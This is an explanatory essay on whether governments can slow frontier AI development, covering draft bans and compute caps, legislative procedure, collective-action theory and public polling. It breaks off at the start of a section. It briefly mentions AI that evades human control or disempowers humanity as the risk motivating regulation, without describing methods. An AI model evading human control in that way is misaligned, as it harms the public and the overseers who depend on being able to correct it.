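# Can government slow frontier AI research? Industry power and the persuasion of elected officials

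## What slowing frontier AI means and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power. Many people outside those companies, and some inside them, want governments to slow this work. Their usual reason is that nobody yet knows how to keep control of a system much more capable than its makers. They disagree about whether a slowdown is politically possible.

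One camp thinks trying to slow frontier AI is hopeless because a few rich firms care intensely about staying free to build it, while public worry has so far had little effect. The other camp, which includes people who have worked on state policy, thinks elected officials can often be persuaded, as long as advocates know what would count as winning, who will oppose them and who could join them.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or outperforms people across most kinds of mental work, and to pause the most advanced AI development until new rules exist. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled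 to agree on much milder rules.

Whether governments can regulate AI is a separate question from whether they can slow it, though people on both sides often merge the two. A slowdown policy is a government measure that makes more capable frontier models arrive later than they otherwise would. Transparency laws make developers publish safety plans or report incidents but do not limit what they may build, so a legislature could pass several without delaying the next model. The same is true of whistleblower protections, which shield employees who report dangers. Either might lead to delay indirectly, if a reported incident frightened legislators into passing a stricter law, but the stricter law would then be the cause of the delay.

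### Measures that would cause delay

Five kinds of measure could fit the definition: caps or licences for large training runs, limits on chips, limits on data centres, strict liability, and an outright ban.

Developers produce a model through a training run, a computation spread over thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A cap forbids runs above a stated size, which closes off one of the main routes to a stronger model. A licensing requirement makes the developer wait for an official's approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

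The Sanders-Casar bill sets a threshold ten times the treaty's. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, developers of such systems would need a federal charter and would have to submit plans before development and win approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the treaty's limit but under the bill's. Congress could adopt a cap or a licence for the whole country, and a state legislature could try one for companies that train within its borders.

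Limits on chips would delay new models by restricting how much computing power anyone can assemble. The US Commerce Department can restrict chip exports without a new statute, but export controls slow only foreign developers. Restricting American firms would probably take an act of Congress or a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments locate existing chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and university groups as well as large companies.

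A halt on building data centres, which house the chips, would leave developers with roughly the capacity they already have. Congress or a state legislature could impose one, and county and city governments can refuse planning permission for individual sites. In March, Senator Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Companies could respond by building abroad, or by switching existing chips from serving customers to training models.

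Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its AI caused however careful it had been, whereas ordinary negligence law requires an injured person to show that the company was careless. That financial risk might lead a firm to test for longer before release, or leave it unable to find an insurer. State legislatures and state courts could adopt strict liability, since most American injury law is state law. Kohler (2025) points out in *Technology Federalism* that even existing rules oblige developers to weigh their exposure for foreseeable harm. Congress could also legislate. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a federal duty of care towards users, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The effect on research is uncertain in either case, because liability arises from harm, most harm occurs after release, and a company could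 go on training stronger models for its own use.

A ban would cause delay only while it was in force, and only within the territory of the legislature that passed it. The same territorial limit applies to every measure on the list. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, they estimate it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. These figures are rough and come from people arguing for a worldwide agreement, but if they are close to right, a national law could greatly slow American research while only slightly slowing progress at the world's frontier.

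### Drafting a ban

A legislature that wanted to stop research aimed at machines more capable than people would have trouble writing a law that separated it from permitted research. Nobody has built such a machine, so the drafter cannot point to an example. General-purpose systems and tools for designing drugs also rely on much of the same mathematics, hardware and staff, and few legislators want to lose the drug-design tools. Casar stressed to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

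The simplest limit is a cap on the number of operations used to train a model, which inspectors can check. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A team that learned to train today's best model with a tenth of the operations would not break the cap, but its discovery would allow models that the cap had previously ruled out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a separate restriction on research into AI algorithms, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. Someone would then have to decide which research papers are illegal, which again requires a line between permitted and forbidden work.

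*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems able to disempower humanity. To catch dangerous systems earlier, the bill would also forbid any system with a "precursor" characteristic, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six characteristics it lists is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

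Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors' press release credits existing models with that capacity. If the sponsors are right about current models, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. Reason is a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, but its objection rests on the sponsors' own words. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it, and nearly all of the narrower bill's prohibition would depend on it.

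A broad ban can also fail to win the support of people a campaign for a slowdown would expect to have on its side. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has asked the Senate to create an AI agency, is open to a pause of several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill.

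ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft written by a campaign group, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence, but it is nearly impossible to test before such a system exists, so the bill relies mainly on its rules on precursors. These cover computing power, four skills (such as cyberattack and the manipulation of people) and one "accelerant", automated AI research. It would be no defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

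Under the accelerant clause, research counts as automated when an AI system shapes its aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore try to stay within the law by having an employee sign off at every stage. The bill discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines dangerous skills, but it has no such wording for automated research, where a laboratory would have most reason to look for a loophole.

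A drafter could also define the ban by the developer's purpose. Criminal law often works this way. Intent separates murder from lesser killings, and conspiracy law covers people who agree to commit a crime but never carry it out. A statute could make it an offence to agree, or to hire staff, to build an AI more capable than humans in general. Several companies have publicly announced that goal, so intent would be easy to prove at first, but they would soon learn to describe the same project as a research assistant. To address this, ControlAI proposes a recklessness test, under which developers are guilty if they ran a substantial risk of building superintelligence and a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

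None of these texts would prevent every violation, but even a ban that some people evade could cause delay, because most researchers want to publish, to be paid openly and to have their neighbours think well of them. A ban could also push some of the work towards secretive teams with fewer safeguards, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Both the American and the British drafts leave many of the details to officials, who would write and update the rules after the vote. That suits a fast-moving technology, but it also means that companies could contest the limits again while officials are writing the rules.

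### How a state bill becomes law

So far, California and other states have been the main testing ground for American AI law. Procedure varies by state (Nebraska's legislature has only one chamber), but a bill usually becomes law as follows.

| Stage | What happens | How an opponent can stop or weaken the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A legislator introduces the bill | Talk likely sponsors out of it, or find one for a milder rival |
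| Committee | Members hear witnesses, amend the text and vote; a costly bill often faces a second, fiscal committee | Persuade the chair never to schedule it, or the members to cut its main provisions |
| Floor vote | The whole chamber debates, amends and votes | Persuade leaders to leave it off the calendar, or win a majority against it |
| Second chamber | The other chamber repeats the committee and floor stages | Try everything again with new people |
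| Final text | Both chambers pass identical wording | Prolong the disagreement until the session ends |
| Governor | The governor signs or vetoes the bill | Obtain a veto, or use the threat of one to extract amendments |
| Override | The legislature can overturn a veto, usually with two-thirds of each chamber | Hold just over a third of one chamber |

A bill's supporters have to win at every stage before the override, so opponents can block it by winning at one. A bill that faced six independent decisions, with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, would become law about 26 per cent of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Real decisions are not independent, since a governor's doubts in June affect what a committee will pass in April, but the calculation explains why popular bills fail so often. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, survived what Kohler called "furious opposition"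 and several rounds of revision before the governor vetoed it.

The same obstacles also make an existing law hard to weaken. When Colorado's Senate majority leader tried to narrow the state's 2024 AI law, parts of the technology industry thought the changes were too small, and the bill died in the last hours of the session. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reports that the governor and other leaders then tried and failed to postpone the law's start date.

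### States, Congress and other governments

A federal bill passes through similar stages, and most also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Few get far. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed even modest proposals, such as a bill on scam advertising, as "Introduced". States pass laws when Congress does not, as they did on privacy. After California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, at least nineteen states adopted comprehensive privacy laws by early 2025, while Congress passed no equivalent. California's laws matter especially for AI because many frontier companies work there, and a firm that must change its practices for one large state may find it cheaper to change them everywhere.

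Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. States also have powers over AI companies' customers. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* notes that 22 states are the main regulators of workplace safety and that all states administer Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that finances about a fifth of national health spending. Such powers can determine where companies sell AI, but they would slow research only if companies lost enough sales to leave it short of money.

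Congress can cancel much of this through preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters want one national rule instead of separate state rules. Critics respond that state and local officials are often the first to hear complaints and see patterns of harm, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports. Kohler's *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (2025) recounts a failed attempt in 2025 to halt state AI regulation. Congress could still act, so a company that loses in California can ask it for preemption, but the company would then be the side that has to win at every stage of the legislative process.

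In Britain, ministers control most of Parliament's time and usually command a majority. A member can introduce a bill without them, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel did with ControlAI's ban, but such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, so advocates mainly have to persuade the government. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticises the government for promising a bill on advanced AI but not introducing one by December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only on a voluntary basis, according to a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank.

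In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopt them. The EU's AI Act already binds frontier developers, and Forkast, a news site, reported that officials had used it to request information from over 30 AI companies. The Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before release. It therefore wouldn't restrict a developer that trained a stronger model in California and kept it out of Europe.

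## Why a few firms might defeat a worried public

Blocking a bill at one stage is easier than carrying it through all of them, which helps whichever side wants no new law. Pessimists about a slowdown think the companies will also try much harder than the public. Their reasoning goes back to the American economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler and the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote long before frontier AI existed.

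### Why shared interests often go undefended

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups often fail to work together for something all their members want. If a campaign wins cleaner air, people who ignored it breathe the cleaner air too. Each person therefore does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. If most people do this, the campaign never starts, even though everyone would have gained from it.

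A group with few members can escape the problem, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone. A large group has to force members to contribute, as with compulsory union dues, or offer them some private reward for joining. Econlib's biography of Olson describes his "by-product theory", in which an organisation sells its members something they want for themselves and spends the profit on lobbying. A motoring club, for example, might attract members with breakdown cover and use part of their fees to campaign for better roads.

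A concentrated interest is a small group whose members each have a large stake in a policy. A diffuse interest is a large group whose members each have a small stake, even if their combined stake is large. Olson's argument implies that concentrated interests will usually be better organised.

Stigler applied this idea to government in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He took from Olson the view that compact groups of producers would out-organise consumers (ProMarket, 2021). He also explained why voters don't correct the imbalance. A traveller who chooses between train and plane on each trip has a reason to learn about both, but a voter who chooses a representative once every few years, on hundreds of issues at once, gains almost nothing by studying any one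 of them. Elections therefore filter out mild preferences, even those that most people share. Parties also need votes and resources, and an industry can help with both. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the many people who each save a little money as a result are unlikely to notice.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways ran mostly long journeys, where trucks competed poorly. Both results fit his theory. Limits were also looser where roads were better, but this would also be expected if legislatures only wanted to protect their roads. He then tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. More than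 half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article.

Readers now associate the article with "regulatory capture", in which an agency serves the firms it oversees. Stigler never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The economist Sam Peltzman has since defended a milder version of the theory. He accepts that some rules make people safer but notes that they can still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Small companies find it harder than established ones to afford the high cost of proving to American regulators that a new drug is safe and effective. The banking reforms of 2010 led many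 smaller banks to close or sell up.

Stigler's theory suggests that the largest AI companies would fight a cap on their own training runs but might accept, or even request, rules that mainly burden their rivals. A $50 million licence, for example, would be a nuisance to a frontier developer but could bankrupt a start-up. Such rules could regulate the largest companies heavily without slowing their research.

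### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Wilson thought capture was too simple an explanation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he and his contributors studied nine regulatory programmes, and he sorted their politics by who bears the burden and who benefits. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) describes the four resulting types. The examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton textbook chapter on the same scheme.

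| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics: unions and employers fight over workplace safety | Entrepreneurial politics: Congress closes tax loopholes |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: sugar growers win subsidies that cost each shopper a little | Majoritarian politics: Congress creates Social Security in 1935 |

A slowdown policy seems similar to closing tax loopholes, because a few developers would bear most of the cost and any benefit would go to nearly everyone. Wilson called this type of policy entrepreneurial because it usually takes a political entrepreneur, someone willing to work long hours organising people who would otherwise do nothing. According to the textbook chapter, such policies usually fail against organised opponents. One example is stronger background checks at American gun shows, which Congress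 rejected several times although large majorities in both parties supported them.

Frontier AI may not belong in that category. DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. That is roughly the situation with AI now. A software engineer might lose her job to the next model or double her income with it, so she can't yet tell which side her interests are on. The textbook chapter adds that politics helps decide who bears the costs, since whoever drafts a policy can shift them from one group to another. The chapter therefore sorts issues by whether each side has organised, which an advocate can check before starting a campaign.

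### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed rule would cost five firms $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 200 million adults. The firms would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $20 billion, a net gain of $10 billion for the country. Suppose also that every $10 million either side spends on lobbying shifts the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point.

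One dollar then shifts the chance by one in a billion, so its expected return is the spender's own stake divided by a billion.

| Who is deciding whether to spend | Stake | Expected return on one dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | $2 billion | $2 |
| One adult | $100 | $0.0000001 |
| All adults, if they could act as one | $20 billion | $20 |

A firm doubles the money it spends even if the other four spend nothing, while an adult who gives a dollar gets back a hundred-thousandth of a cent. If every adult gave a dollar, the resulting $200 million would raise the chance of passage by 20 points, which is worth $20 to each of them. But each would do slightly better by keeping the dollar while everyone else paid. In practice, the first few million dollars probably buy more influence than the last few, so no firm would spend without limit. A firm would still have far more incentive to spend than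 an adult, because its stake is 20 million times as large.

With these numbers, lobbying pays only for someone with more than $1 billion at stake, so even a large increase in the public's total stake may not make it worthwhile for any individual. Suppose the rule would reduce everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and each adult values the reduction at $100,000. The public's total stake is then $20 trillion, or 2,000 times the firms', but each dollar an adult spends on lobbying still returns only a hundredth of a cent to that adult. People who campaign against AI risk without pay must have motives this calculation leaves out, such as conviction or anger, so we can't use it to estimate how many others might join them.

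If one firm stops opposing the rule but stays neutral, little changes, because the other four still have $2 billion each at stake and nobody is paying to promote the rule. But if that firm expects to gain $2 billion from the rule, perhaps because it already complies and its rivals do not, it has a financial reason to lobby for it. The other four could still outspend it, but legislators would hear from a company with inside knowledge that the rule is workable. The risk for the public is that this firm wants a rule it can meet easily and its rivals cannot. It might settle for a licence that its own next model is sure to get, and the rule would then delay nothing at the frontier.

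Now suppose all five firms oppose the rule, but it would save each of a union's million members $3,000 in lost wages. No single member has a financial reason to lobby. But the union already collects dues, and its members' combined stake of $3 billion is well above the billion-dollar line, so it campaigns and the rest of the public benefits without contributing. The firms could respond by offering the union job guarantees worth $4 billion if it drops the rule. The union would gain more than it would from the rule, the firms would still save $6 billion, and the public would lose its only organised ally.

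Angry voters can also threaten a legislator's seat because people who are going to vote anyway can switch candidates with no extra effort. A legislator who won by 10,000 votes out of 300,000 would lose if just over 5,000 supporters, fewer than 2 per cent of voters, switched to the other candidate. Those supporters would have to care enough about the rule to change their vote. That depends on the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects their vote when nobody prompts them, as distinct from what they say when asked about it.

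A legislator who expects such a switch may support the rule before it happens. The textbook chapter treats this as the main exception to its general rule that American politics responds to organised groups and ignores the rest. The exception depends on voters being able to trace an outcome to a politician's own decision, which is hard when a bill dies because a committee chair never scheduled it. Anger also fades, and the chapter predicts that when a disaster brings an issue to public attention, organised opponents will call for more study and wait for people to lose interest.

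### A race between the regulator and the industry

The worked example holds the firms' power constant, but Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, considers what happens when it grows. He imagines a policymaker who wants to serve the public but does not yet know what rules a new technology needs. Laboratory tests can reveal only some of the technology's effects on society. To learn about the rest, she has to watch people use it, which means letting the industry grow and gain political power. By the time she knows which rule to adopt, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

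Callander argues that an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has and how its voters are spread across electoral districts. A rich company can be weak on the other counts. Apple, for example, had a net income of $39.5 billion in 2014 but employed fewer than 100,000 people, according to the Princeton chapter. Still, money alone can give an industry considerable power. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Following Olson, he advises anyone predicting a political outcome to weigh the organised groups on each side and pay less attention to polls.

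Callander gives no equations, but his assumptions imply that slowing the industry's growth may not help the policymaker regulate it. Suppose she will know enough to act once the industry's annual revenue reaches $500 billion, but the industry becomes too strong to regulate at $300 billion (these figures are also invented). She loses whether the industry takes three years to grow that large or ten. A slowdown helps her only if she can use the extra time to learn in some other way, such as from safety research that does not depend on wide use of the product.

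Otherwise she has to make it harder for the industry to turn size into power, which is the aim of both of Callander's remedies. The legislature could give authority to an independent agency early on. The industry would then struggle to undo the decision, partly because most Senate bills need a supermajority, although it might capture the agency instead. Alternatively, regulation could keep the richest companies separate from those with many employees and a popular message, so that no single firm has every source of power. It might do this by separating companies that build models from companies that make applications from them.

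Callander also expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that suit their own technology and put later companies at a disadvantage. Newcomers would then have a reason to copy the leaders' methods instead of exploring other approaches. This might delay some advances, but it would also strengthen the companies that a slowdown has to restrain.

His account is a verbal argument with no data on AI. It also concerns a policymaker looking for the best rule, whereas someone who only wants delay may need to know much less.

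### Replies to the pessimists

That last possibility is central to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Grace responds to the worry that ignorant officials would write the wrong rules. She thinks badly informed rules slow things down every day, usually by accident, because obstructing a complicated activity takes far less understanding than making it run well. Similarly, public hostility has held back genetic engineering even though most people don't know how it works. If she is right, Callander's policymaker could act early, while the industry is still weak.

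Grace offers this as a tentative expectation, and it is more convincing about what happens after a rule passes than about whether one will pass. A clumsy rule burdens more people, and some of them will organise against it. If a rule aimed at five AI developers also delayed every hospital that wanted to use a diagnostic program, the hospitals would join the opposition. Clumsy rules may also leave gaps, as a cap on training runs does once training becomes more efficient.

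In his reply to the pessimists, Wilson called a single theory of regulatory politics "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". He gave weight to ideas, professional training and officials' fear of blame. An official at the US drug regulator, for example, dreads approving a drug that turns out to cause birth defects more than delaying one that might have saved patients. An AI agency with the power to withhold approval might come to favour delay for the same reason, even if its founders had not planned it.

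Political entrepreneurs have also won unlikely victories. The Princeton chapter describes how Representative Henry Waxman and others helped people with rare diseases to organise, after which Congress passed a law to encourage drugs for them. In the 1986 tax reform, Congress closed dozens of loopholes at once and lowered tax rates to win over wealthy and upper-middle-class taxpayers. Both are weak precedents for a cap on AI training, because the drug companies received subsidies and the tax reform gave many people an immediate gain. A cap would impose an immediate loss on the developers in return for a safety benefit that nobody could see.

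Another reply is that AI will provoke organised opposition even without safety campaigners. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, an online essay from 2023, argues that ChatGPT gave lawyers, doctors, writers and other professionals direct experience of being replaced. It predicts that they will demand protection and get it, because legislators, donors and civil servants mostly come from the same class. The measures would include bans on AI in certain professions, more occupational licensing, liability for developers and licences to develop AI at all. The essay predicts that these rules will not be well designed for safety, but that together they will slow both deployment and research.

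Olson's logic can also work against the companies, since professions already have associations, dues and lobbyists. The argument is weaker when it moves from deployment to research, because lost sales slow research only if they leave developers short of money. The professions could push for licensing of development itself, but most have no obvious reason to, because a rule about who may practise law gives lawyers what they need.

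A commenter on the essay agreed that lawyers might defeat an invention that harmed only lawyers, but argued that AI promises gains to nearly everyone, including many people whose jobs it threatens. The commenter also thought fear of falling behind China would deter the United States from slowing research, and that technology companies could block a slowdown by winning over any one of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. The essay's author replied that agencies can do a great deal under existing laws, as when a federal agency halted evictions during the Covid pandemic without a new vote in Congress. But the Supreme Court ended that moratorium in 2021, so the example also supports the commenter's point about the courts.

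Grace's essay offers an answer to the argument about China. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, but one who builds alone also takes ten from the other, so both build. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses ten. If your rival builds, you can expect to lose six units by building and ten by holding back. If your rival holds back, you can expect to lose one unit by building and nothing by holding back. Each player now does best by copying the other, which makes an agreement possible.

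Grace stresses that she made up these payoffs, and the result depends heavily on them. If a disaster counts as a loss of ten units, holding back when a rival does is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 45 per cent. If it counts as a loss of 1,000 units, because extinction is far worse than losing a contest, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough. Officials who think the risk is negligible will want to race in either case, so her answer would persuade only governments that already take the danger seriously. Those governments would also need a way to check that the rival was holding back.

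The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, thinks regulation to slow research would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like scientific progress, which creates jobs and cures diseases. This reason has little to do with powerful firms, and if he is right, there is no suppressed majority for an entrepreneur to organise. Grace responds by listing valuable technologies that societies have slowed over safety or ethics, from nuclear energy to human cloning.

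The two camps also debated this in an online discussion among people worried about AI. One side said that special interests generally have the advantage because they care deeply about an issue while the public hardly cares. They cited the pause in federal funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted only three years. The other side said that Congress often acts when the public is paying little attention and experts agree. Their examples included ARPA-E, a federal agency that funds energy research, and a large subsidy for geothermal power. They thought the main trouble with AI was that officials kept asking what to do and the experts had no answer or disagreed.

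The optimists' examples prove less than they seem to. Public spending on energy creates grateful recipients, and no group of companies stood to lose billions from it. The optimists' better argument was that few firms are involved. If the most advanced AI costs more than $1 billion to build, there might be fewer than 20 developers in the Western world to oversee, and each would have a reason to report rivals who cheated. That would make a law easier to enforce, but on Olson's account it would also make it easier for the companies to organise against the bill. Another participant pointed out that smoking bans did eventually defeat the tobacco industry, but that came about fifty years after scientists linked cigarettes to cancer, and few people who want AI slowed think they have that long.

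### Premises that need evidence

Olson's arithmetic is sound if people act on self-interest, but the conclusion that AI companies will win also depends on several factual claims. One is that worried voters will not change their vote over AI. Surveys can show how many people are worried, but they are less reliable at showing who would abandon a candidate over it. Another is that money changes what legislators do. The worked example assumed a price for influence, and if the true price were a hundred times higher, lobbying would be unprofitable even for the firms.

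The pessimists also assume that the companies will stay united and that the other organised groups will stay out or accept small concessions. Testimony on bills and records of which clauses were dropped before the vote can test this. The history of other technologies can help show whether clumsy rules cause lasting delay. The optimists' claim about expert agreement depends on how much experts actually agree about AI.

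Perhaps the most important premise, in the simplest versions of the theory, is that officials have no opinions of their own and go wherever the pressure is greatest. The Princeton chapter calls this view old-fashioned and compares government to a sailing boat, pushed about by wind and tide but steered by a crew with a destination in mind. A legislator who feared advanced AI and held a safe seat could work for a slowdown without any lobby behind her. If many legislators are like this, or would be after a few good conversations, the pessimists have overestimated how much organisation the public needs.

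## What polls show, and how far officials follow them

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 63 per cent chose too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported almost the same share, 64 per cent, from an Associated Press-NORC poll. The similarity is reassuring because Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16 per cent did, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed.

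Public concern about AI has levelled off since 2023, however, even though models have improved enormously. Pew also asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June, 52 per cent of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the concerned share was 37 per cent in 2021, jumped from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and has barely moved since. Advocates therefore can't assume that further progress will worry more people.

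Most people also want the government to do more. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent said too little, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans. Part of the gap between the parties may be because Democrats had more reason to find fault with a Republican administration.

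In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Both sides of a debate over licensing could therefore appeal to public distrust, with opponents citing distrust of officials and supporters citing distrust of the companies.

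### When a question mentions a cost

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 that campaigners often quote. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans.

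This is better evidence than a question that mentions no trade-off, but it is still ambiguous. The word "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist. Data security is popular in its own right. Gallup also didn't specify a rule or a length of delay, so someone who would wait two months for a privacy rule would give the same answer as someone who would wait ten years for proof that a model was safe.

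Gallup also found that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 per cent wanted both the rules and an American lead. They can have both only while the rules do little to slow American AI development. Gallup did not make anyone choose between the two, but in a hearing on a training cap, the companies would ask whether Americans should slow down while China does not.

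In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so the poll shows which one they care about more, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

Another way to test support is to present people with opposing arguments before asking their view. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 about five proposals for AI regulation then before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed all five proposals. This suggests that support for regulation can withstand opposing arguments, though support for a halt might not, because a halt would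 require giving up far more.

### Support for a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, surveyed Americans in 2025 and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. Support for a temporary ban was nearly the same as for the pause in the 2025 survey, but only when the alternative was no regulation.

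| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban would have stopped anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It lost two-thirds of its support when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Those standards were meant to guard against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so voters could choose them and expect to be safe without giving anything up. Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether any standard could make that possible.

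In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, though 21 per cent supported a ban. The results differ partly because the ban covered a wider range of systems, and partly because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. A campaigner could accurately quote the 82 per cent to a legislator, but the figure is a poor predictor of how voters would react to a real bill.

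The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, which makes the results for smaller groups less reliable. It found the oldest voters much more concerned than the youngest, while Pew found adults under 30 the most likely to expect AI to harm society. The questions differed, but either result would be a weak basis for a campaign strategy. The evidence is stronger that people overall prefer something short of a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

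Two-thirds support for "standards" therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds support a slowdown policy. A standard that required proof that a model can be controlled before a training run could delay new models for years, and companies that fear such a rule have a reason to offer a transparency law instead.

### Agreement and salience

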